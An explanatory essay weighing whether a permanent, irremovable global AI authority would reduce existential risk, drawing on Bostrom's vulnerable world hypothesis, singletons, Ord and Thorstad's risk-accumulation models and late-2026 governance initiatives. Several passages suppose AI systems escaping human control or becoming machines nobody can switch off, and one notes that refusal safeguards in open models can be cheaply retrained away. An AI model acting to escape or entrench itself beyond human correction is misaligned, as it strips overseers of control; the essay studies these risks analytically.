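# Would a permanent global AI authority make humanity safer?

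## What a permanent global AI authority would be

A permanent global AI authority is a hypothetical world body with the power to inspect, forbid and stop dangerous AI development anywhere. Once it existed, no state, vote or uprising could remove it. Some writers think technologies able to destroy civilization will keep appearing, and that only such a body could guard against them indefinitely. Others reply that if it made a serious mistake early on, or fell into the wrong hands, nobody could ever undo the damage.

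### Existential catastrophe and existential security

Both camps borrow their vocabulary from philosophers who study threats to humanity's survival. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe, which Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

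Bostrom notes that most discussion had covered only extinction, the obvious case. He adds three more classes. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, by which he means close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of what it could have achieved. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

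A lasting world tyranny could fall under at least two of these classes. A regime that froze technology would be permanent stagnation. Bostrom describes roughly this scenario, in which a stable global regime blocks further change, and ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation together make its overthrow impossible. A regime that let technology mature and then used it to keep most people miserable would be a flawed realization. Ord puts such outcomes in a separate class, unrecoverable dystopia.

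Both sides can sincerely say that they want to avoid existential catastrophe, so the disagreement is not between one side that cares about survival and another that cares about freedom. Bostrom has made arguments that support each side. He argues that some future dangers might require every state to monitor every significant group or individual on its territory. He later developed this idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger. But he also grants that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world's population continually would, without adequate safeguards, create very significant existential risks of its own, such as a repressive totalitarian regime.

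Under these definitions, whether a disaster is existential can depend on whether it is permanent. A world dictatorship that killed millions and collapsed after eighty years would be horrific, but if humanity recovered, it would not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. If the dictatorship could never end, it would be an existential catastrophe. This is awkward for people who want a permanent authority, because the permanence they value in a good one would turn a bad one into the disaster they fear.

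Critics of permanence who want a removable authority need to explain what would keep existential risk low after its removal. Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, and he treats escaping immediate danger as a separate task from building safeguards that last. A treaty that held for thirty years and then collapsed would have accomplished only the first task, unless the danger had passed in the meantime.

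Staying safe doesn't have to mean halting technology, though. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. The crew could burn just enough fuel to hover, which would keep the rocket up longer, but it would still crash when the tank ran dry. The better policy is to burn enough fuel to reach space. On this view, an authority that kept everyone alive by halting technology forever would itself have caused an existential catastrophe, in the form of stagnation. An authority over AI alone would presumably not go that far, but how much it halted would depend on how much it considered dangerous.

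People also agree on this goal a little less than it sounds, because extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but deciding whether a mature civilization is "flawed" takes a value judgment, as Bostrom acknowledges. Two people could agree that a world government was orderly, prosperous and impossible to remove, yet disagree about whether it was a catastrophe or had prevented one.

### The singleton

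The standard term for a world with one power at the top is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom's agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

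The definition leaves open what kind of agency a singleton is, so world government in the ordinary sense is only one type among many. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart as possible singletons. He also describes a case with no ruler. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favor other followers, and monitoring is good enough to catch cheats. Once the code has enough followers, everyone else is better off joining, and it spreads to the whole world. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate what people do, Bostrom would call the result a singleton.

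A singleton also doesn't have to be monolithic or intrusive. Its inhabitants could pursue quite different aims and elect the people who run it, as in a liberal democracy. It might instead be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and is almost undetectable in daily life. This last possibility is probably the most attractive one a defender of permanent authority can offer, since it would govern so little.

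An AI authority that no state, vote or uprising could remove would have the first of Bostrom's two powers more or less by definition. It wouldn't obviously need the second, because a body that inspects data centers and shuts down training runs doesn't need to set taxes or draw borders. But it is hard to see how an agency could hold off every army on Earth indefinitely and remain a narrow technical regulator. It would at least need the capacity to expand beyond that role, and the people under it would have to trust that it won't.

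A singleton also need not be permanent. Bostrom says only that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. A permanent authority could still change its staff and rules. Voters might replace its directors every four years and rewrite its list of banned experiments, but it would still be permanent if they could not abolish it. How reassuring this is depends on whether the authority would keep holding fair elections and accepting the results when it could ignore voters and survive.

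### Degrees of permanence

People call all sorts of institutions permanent, and most of them are nothing of the kind. One way to sort them is to ask what it would take to end them:

1. Members may leave at will. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a withdrawal clause, and North Korea walked out in 1994 during a dispute over inspections.
2. Members must renew it. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a team, jointly with the world's chemical weapons watchdog, to identify who was using such weapons in Syria. The team ran on mandates of about a year. Russia vetoed a renewal in 2017 and the team closed.
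3. Members can change it, but only with great difficulty. An amendment to the UN Charter needs the support of two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. States have managed this only a handful of times since 1945.
4. The law forbids changing it. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, rules out any amendment that would touch its principles of human dignity and democracy or do away with the federal states.
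5. Nobody is physically able to remove it. There is no example. The nearest things are hypothetical: a regime that spots every conspirator before the conspiracy forms, or a machine too capable for anyone to switch off.

The scale is rough, because how hard an institution is to change can differ from how hard it is to leave. The European Union's member states must generally all agree to amend its founding treaties, but Britain left in 2020 under a clause that lets any member withdraw.

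The dispute over a permanent AI authority is about the last step. It is much further from the step before it, legal permanence, than the other steps are from each other, because legal permanence lasts only as long as enough people go along with it. In 1884, France's parliament banned amendments to the republican form of government. In July 1940, after the German invasion, the parliament voted full powers to Marshal Pétain, which ended the republic even though nobody had repealed the ban.

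A treaty with the words "in perpetuity" in it would therefore not create the permanence that the two sides are arguing about. A great power willing to accept the consequences could still break out of it, so the treaty couldn't guarantee protection forever. A future generation could also still get rid of an abusive authority, perhaps with terrible suffering.

An authority can also be more permanent than its charter provides, so you can't tell how permanent it is just by reading the charter. Suppose states set up an authority for a twenty-year term, and by year nineteen it controls enough surveillance and force to stop anyone from closing it. Its charter is on the second step of the scale, but the authority itself is on the fifth. Whoever (or whatever) runs it then decides whether it shuts down on schedule.

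### Where governments stand in late 2026

No body with these powers exists, permanent or otherwise, and what governments are discussing is much milder.

The United Nations has two new AI institutions, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a forum for discussion, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which provides evidence. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the Panel published its preliminary report there (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Later that month, China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*,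 2026), which falls far short of a mandate to shut down other countries' laboratories.

The closest thing to a government proposal for a real authority came on September 21, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's session. The statement, published by the President of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), was signed by 22 people, including leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Verification is a serious power if states agree to it, but the signatories do not propose any power to forbid or stop anything. They also do not specify how long the institution would last or how a member could leave. Neither the United States nor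 China signed.

The American position makes anything stronger unlikely for now. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that on September 22 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Later that day, President Trump dismissed international control of the technology as a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). He had not softened his position by November 19, when Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A global authority can't work without the United States, which is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

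In late September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The incident channel and the principle on military decisions are useful, but either government can abandon them at any time.

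The most recent initiative is British. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, set out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four parts:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
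- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's core principle is that humans must "always" retain control over AI. This commitment is permanent, but Burnham's plan creates no new institution to enforce it.

Even campaigners who want much tougher rules have mostly looked to national governments. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) responded to the September speeches for the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. He demanded that every country enforce its own licensing, liability for companies, criminal liability for their executives, and a halt to AI that improves itself.

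No government has publicly proposed an AI authority that its members could not leave or dissolve. Independent researchers have drafted AI treaties with their own terms on duration and exit. Standing international organizations with no end date are common, and the institution that the September signatories have in mind might well become one. It would then fall somewhere on the first three steps of the scale, depending on terms that states have not yet drafted.

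## The case for: dangerous inventions cannot be taken back

People can't un-invent a technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) uses this fact to argue that surviving future technology may take far more policing and global governance than the world has now. He doesn't argue for a permanent authority, but his argument is the natural starting point for anyone who wants one.

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Inventions cannot be undone, so humanity's strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ball.

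The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version of this worry to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if there had been an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, such as sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

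In this version of history, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. Even if he and Einstein convince President Roosevelt, and the United States closes every university physics department, the physicists will wonder what the danger is, and some will work it out. Physicists abroad will make the same discovery independently.

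After a few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate all glass, batteries and magnets. They watch everyone closely and perhaps execute people on the spot for hiding a windowpane. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions and fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb. Even then, the survivors would remember the method, and their descendants could use it once they relearned how to make glass and generators. Even if everyone forgot the method, physicists would eventually rediscover it.

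The long history of life on Earth seems to be weak evidence of what a deliberate inventor could do. On stage in *How civilization could destroy itself*, Chris Anderson suggested to Bostrom that easy nuclear explosions were never a real possibility, because if they were, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but hardly ever happen by chance, like stacking ten blocks on top of one another.

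### What the hypothesis states

The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the world as it is now, and he gives it three features:

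1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things on their territory, including things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few "the apocalyptic residual".

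He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than twice the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less.

This threshold is well short of extinction. Bostrom sets it there because he wants to know what would justify drastic measures, and he thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept a lot more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. That threat could plausibly justify measures that people could later reverse, but it is less clear that it would justify a permanent authority, since humanity could recover from devastation on this scale. A stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the default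 result is an existential catastrophe, would better support permanence. Bostrom mentions this version but sets it aside.

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to cause mass destruction, will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. Much of the danger comes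 from the size of the world's population. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people.

On stage with Anderson, Bostrom named swarms of mosquito-sized killer drones and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, among the possible sources of this kind of black ball. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, and to help release it. Nielsen thinks the safeguards that developers train into their systems to make them refuse such requests are easy to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an open model to be much more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

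In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. From the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, largely thanks to submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have suffered relatively little damage. Each side would then have had to fear that the other was about to strike, and a war could have started even if neither wanted one.

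Bostrom says a race to build superintelligence could work in a similar way. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. He also notes that advances in AI, sensors and drones together threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and the combined harm is devastating even without a powerful actor. Bostrom's example is a world in which ordinary greenhouse gas emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.

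Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that leads people to devastate civilization by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954, American scientists calculated that their Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, and Teller's colleagues had made a similar mistake, the first nuclear test in 1945 would have ended life on Earth.

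A world authority may not help much with Type-0 risks. Bostrom defines these as cases in which the key actors would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they have misjudged the danger. An authority could misjudge it too. It might do better by insisting on more study, but that advantage would come from its caution rather than its power over states.

### Why the milder remedies fall short

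Bostrom settles on policing and global governance after ruling out the alternatives. Stopping technology altogether would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic, and would amount to permanent stagnation. He favors slowing particular dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make nuclear bombs easier to build. These measures can delay the danger, but they don't solve the problem if defense remains much harder than attack.

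Changing people's motives also has limited promise. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because people know so little about the technology in question. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore also uncertain by several factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten. If the uncertainty spans four factors of ten, the chance of landing in that gap is 0.3 divided by 4, or 7.5%.

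Motives matter more when the danger comes from a few states than when it comes from millions of people. The ability to strike first without fear of retaliation would be much less alarming if the rivals were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. But when millions of people do the damage, small temptations are enough. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% of annual income would tempt that half.

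Secrecy can at best delay the spread of a dangerous invention, since other people can make the same discovery. Restricting materials works well for scarce ones like enriched uranium, but hardly at all for common ones like glass. In some fields, governments could create scarcity on purpose. For example, Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die.

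Each of these remedies fails against some imaginable black ball, so none of them gives general protection. But a partial remedy might be enough for the black balls actually in the urn, if there are any. A recent example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones and which might therefore evade immune defenses. According to Nielsen, many of the scientists who had been working toward them published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work, without any world authority forcing them to. But voluntary restraint works only if every capable lab joins in, and the number of capable labs will probably grow.

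### Total surveillance and global governance

For the worst Type-1 technologies, states would have to catch anyone who started preparing an attack. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this could require. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI systems interpret the video and sound in real time and pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall rather than an estimate for a real design.

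Perfect policing at home would not stop a government from launching a first strike. To prevent that, Bostrom wants a global institution that can forbid all states to use a black ball destructively, and inspect them as intrusively as necessary to make sure they comply. It might keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state cheats. Some technologies would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, then a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy.

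*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applies this weakest-link reasoning to AI and calls it the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows. AI technology crosses borders easily, so a gap in one country's rules could put the whole world at risk.

A global AI authority would be narrower than what Bostrom describes, since AI is only one possible source of black balls, but it might still slow the arrival of others. Nielsen thinks superintelligent AI would act as a "supercharger" for science, and could quickly uncover cheap ways to kill most of humanity that people would otherwise take centuries to find, or never find. An authority that controlled such AI would have some control over how fast new inventions arrive. But the same AI could also speed up defensive inventions, so holding it back could delay those too.

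It is also uncertain whether the narrower authority could avoid the panopticon. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is skeptical of global control, points out that nobody has shown how to enforce worldwide limits on AI without monitoring all its uses.

### Why protection would have to come first

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to set up the surveillance and governance after a black ball comes into view. Both Cold War superpowers knew that nuclear war could annihilate them, and humanity spent well over $10 trillion on the weapons anyway. Decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Even when governments agree that a problem is serious, they need time to negotiate and build institutions, and a few holdouts can delay them for years.

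A dangerous invention could come with very little warning. In his example, a leading biology lab publishes a paper, and soon afterward a blogger explains how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or even hours to react, but a global monitoring system would take many years to build. So the system would have to exist before anyone knew which invention it would be needed to control.

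The historical record is more mixed than the nuclear example suggests. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that states successfully used the Montreal Protocol to deal with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But ozone depletion was slow enough to give them time to negotiate, and a black ball might not give them that time.

Bostrom considers a compromise in which governments build the surveillance system early but leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that building it is risky even if nobody intends to use it. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can run. He also argues that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent frightened governments from rushing through a worse one during a crisis.

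### What permanence adds

So far this argument supports having protection ready, but it doesn't yet show that anyone should make that protection irremovable. A town needs a fire brigade indefinitely, and it is still sensible for the town council to be able to abolish it. A defender of permanence has to add several claims to justify an authority that can't be removed.

One assumption behind a permanent authority is that the danger never ends. Bostrom, however, describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. His "easy nukes" vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to make nuclear weapons, and closes when people develop an affordable defense or lose the ability to make the bombs. If neither happens, the world is "permanently vulnerable". He thinks there may be no adequate defense against nuclear weapons, and he allows that attackers might have the advantage even at technological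 maturity. But he also told Anderson that the urn of possible inventions might hold "golden balls" that protect against the black, catastrophic ones. If one of them closed the last serious vulnerability, a permanent authority would no longer be needed, but nobody could get rid of it.

The danger from AI may be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers how society could keep highly advanced AI systems from escaping human control. Given the economic and strategic pressures, it seems implausible that nobody will ever build systems capable of escaping, and it may be impossible to tell in advance which systems are too dangerous to deploy. The remaining option is to use safeguards that hold each system in "a perennial state of suspension" just short of disaster. These safeguards would have to stay in place for as long as the system was in use, although companies and national governments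 might be able to run them without a world authority.

A ban on building such systems would have to last too. *Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the EA Forum, distinguishes slowing AI down from a moratorium meant to last, which would need an international institution able to maintain it as technology changed. One commenter objected that if the rest of science keeps advancing, AGI will get easier to build, so enforcement would have to keep tightening until it covered every person and every computer. The commenter thought this would itself be an existential catastrophe, and supported a moratorium of years or decades only if it eventually ended. Someone replied that a moratorium can hold for as long as the tools for enforcing it improve faster than the means of evading it. Enforcers would have an advantage at present, because frontier AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies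 can make, but nobody knows how long that will last.

The defender also has to claim that a lapse would be hard to repair, and the timing argument supports this. If an authority takes decades to build and a black ball gives only days of warning, then dissolving the authority in a quiet period leaves people as exposed as if they had never built it. Even if they regretted the decision at once, they might not have time to reverse it.

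The defender must also claim that people who could remove the authority would sooner or later do so while they still needed it. This is the least secure of the added claims, because it is a prediction about politics, which Bostrom's urn does not cover. The chance of such a mistake might be small in any one decade, but it would add up over many centuries.

Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, but he doesn't conclude that the authority should be permanent. He offers "no judgment" on whether the reason outweighs those against, which include the chance that a harmful ideology captures a world government. He thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biology labs, but cautions that their protection might be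 temporary.

Bostrom also leaves open who would govern. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, he and van der Merwe say that effective global governance requires a singleton, but they take no stand on which kind would be best. In the original paper, Bostrom says that in theory it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. His reasoning implies that somebody must have this capacity for as long as the vulnerability lasts. But the capacity could pass from one state or institution to another, as power usually has, and none of them would have to be impossible to remove.

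## The case for: small risks that recur add up

Bostrom's urn argument concerns inventions that nobody has made yet, but another argument for lasting protection relies only on arithmetic. A risk that is small in any one century becomes large over many centuries, so temporary protection may only delay the disaster.

### How risk accumulates

The basic measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it hasn't happened already. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* similarly defines a person's hazard rate for a year as the probability of dying that year, given that the person was alive when it began.

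Suppose humanity's hazard rate is the same in every century, and call it r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r. Surviving two means surviving the first and then the second, so the chance is (1 − r) × (1 − r). The chance of surviving t centuries is (1 − r)^t, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point during those centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^t.

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He doesn't expect it to stay that high, but if it did, humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%. The cumulative risk would be about 84%. Much lower rates also catch up with humanity eventually:

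| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Time until the chance of survival falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | about 380 years |
| 1% | 90% | about 6,900 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | about 69,000 years |
| 0.007% | 99.9% | about 1 million years |

Humanity has already existed for about 300,000 years, so lasting a million isn't an extravagant hope. But to have even odds of lasting that long, it would have to keep its risk to about 0.007% per century, which is about 2,400 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

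The hazard rate could also rise. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilization in which many separate actors hold a technology that could end it. If such a civilization has even odds of lasting 600 years with a constant number of actors, it has even odds of lasting only about 190 years when that number grows by 1% a year.

### What temporary protection buys

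If an authority removed all existential risk for two centuries and then lapsed, the risk might return to one in six per century. In that case, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise from 16% to 23%, because it would face eight dangerous centuries instead of ten. Its chance of surviving 3,000 years would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. The authority would postpone the catastrophe by two centuries without making it less certain in the long run.

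The result is very different if the danger fades. Suppose the risk starts at one in six and halves every century, whether or not there is an authority. Humanity would then have about a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely. A temporary authority that gave complete protection for the first two centuries would raise that to about 92%, and making it permanent could add at most another 8 percentage points.

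A danger might fade because people use the delay to reduce it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company developing AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard from every later system. If the company develops at full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, the chance falls to 8%. But that result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

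Whether protection can safely end also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists, as with nuclear arsenals. Step hazard comes from each advance into unknown territory, such as training a stronger AI. If the danger is mostly step hazard, it ends when humanity has taken the last dangerous step. If it is mostly state hazard, protection has to last as long as the technology does, or until somebody invents a defense.

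State hazard is also a problem for any authority that tries to keep people safe by halting technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting development isn't safe if a risky technology already exists. A world that stayed at a risk of 1% per century would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Further development might produce technical solutions, and it would make society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. A 2024 version of the paper adds that faster progress reduces the time humanity spends at each risky level of technology. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero and may be high. This claim is about technology in general, so it is compatible with blocking a few especially dangerous projects. But it suggests that a permanent authority would have to allow protective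 technology, which requires much better judgment than stopping everything.

### How much a longer term is worth

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad models the value of reducing existential risk for different lengths of time. His models are useful for comparing a temporary authority with a permanent one, though he doesn't discuss world government and is arguing against the view that reducing this risk has astronomical value.

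He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of catastrophe is r in every century, and every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value happens afterward. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r) for the first century, plus v(1 − r)^2 for the second, and so on forever, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

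If an authority removes all risk for N centuries, humanity gets those centuries for certain and then faces the same prospects it would have faced at the start. The gain is therefore N centuries of value. If the risk is 20% per century and v is the value of one century, an authority that lasts 300 years raises the value of the future from 4v to 7v.

Permanent protection is worth more, even if it is imperfect. An authority that cuts the risk in every century by 90%, from 20% to 2%, raises the value of the future from 4v to 49v, a gain of 45v. Thorstad gives this figure to show that even a very optimistic assumption doesn't produce astronomical value. But for choosing between a temporary and a permanent authority, it is more useful to compare this gain with the gain from the same 90% cut over a shorter time.

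Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, calls the length of time that protection lasts its "persistence". Earlier models had covered only protection that lasts one century or forever, and the report fills in the range between them. In Thorstad's simple model, with a starting risk of 20%, a 90% cut is worth this much:

| How long the 90% cut lasts | Value added |
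|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.9v |
| 3 centuries | 2.6v |
| 10 centuries | 8.2v |
| 50 centuries | 28.6v |
| Forever | 45v |

Permanent protection is worth about 17 times as much as 300 years of it. But nearly two-thirds of the gain comes in the first 5,000 years, because a remaining risk of 2% per century will probably destroy humanity within about 3,400 years anyway. An authority would have to remove almost all the risk to protect humanity for much longer. To give humanity even odds of lasting a million years, it would have to remove about 99.97% of a risk of 20% per century.

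The advantage of permanence grows if later centuries are better than earlier ones. Thorstad considers a version in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The 90% cut is then worth about 16v if it lasts three centuries and 2,430v if it lasts forever.

All of this assumes that somebody can provide protection for that long, which Thorstad doubts. He finds it plausible that people today could found international institutions that reduce existential risk for several centuries, but much harder to believe that those institutions, or any successors, will still exist in millions of years.

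Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes keeping risk low as a coordination problem between generations. If the goal is an average risk of one in a million and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, about 100,000 later generations would have to cut their own risk to zero to compensate. Each generation bears only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe and has little power to monitor or punish later generations.

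A defender of permanence would see this as another reason to expect people to abandon a removable authority too early. If nobody can remove the authority, its founders need to succeed only once. Thorstad doesn't propose a permanent authority, and he leaves open whether there are ethical limits on what people may do to bind descendants who had no voice in the agreement.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that every technological civilization might pass through a "time of perils", in which it is powerful enough to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to limit what people do with that power. The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is in such a period now, and that if humanity survives the next few centuries, existential risk will become very low.

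In Thorstad's model of this hypothesis, the risk per century is r for N centuries, then falls to s forever. The chance of surviving the dangerous period is (1 − r)^N. The value of the future is a weighted average of v(1 − s)/s, the value of a world that is already safe, and v(1 − r)/r, the value of a world that stays dangerous forever. The weight on the safe world's value is the chance of surviving the dangerous period.

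Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth 16v. (The text of the penultimate draft gives 160 centuries, but its formula and table both give 16. The higher figure would be correct if the later risk were 0.01%.) Without the safe period, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. The benefit falls to 0.4v if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries and to 0.1v if it lasts 50.

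Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person is almost certain to die whatever they do, and might be better off enjoying the time left.

A temporary authority adds far more value if the danger eventually falls than if it never does. In the two-century example, complete protection until the danger falls raises the value of the future from about 641v to 1,001v, a gain of 360v. If the danger never falls, the same two centuries of protection add only 2v. People who believe in the time of perils therefore have a strong reason to want an authority now, but a much weaker reason to want it to be permanent.

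A weaker reason remains, because a permanent authority that could cut the later risk from 0.1% to 0.01% would add another 9,000v. Under these formulas, it is always worthwhile to keep protection that is effective and harmless, however small the danger. But when the danger is that small, the authority itself has to be extremely safe, since a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of it causing a catastrophe would cancel the whole benefit.

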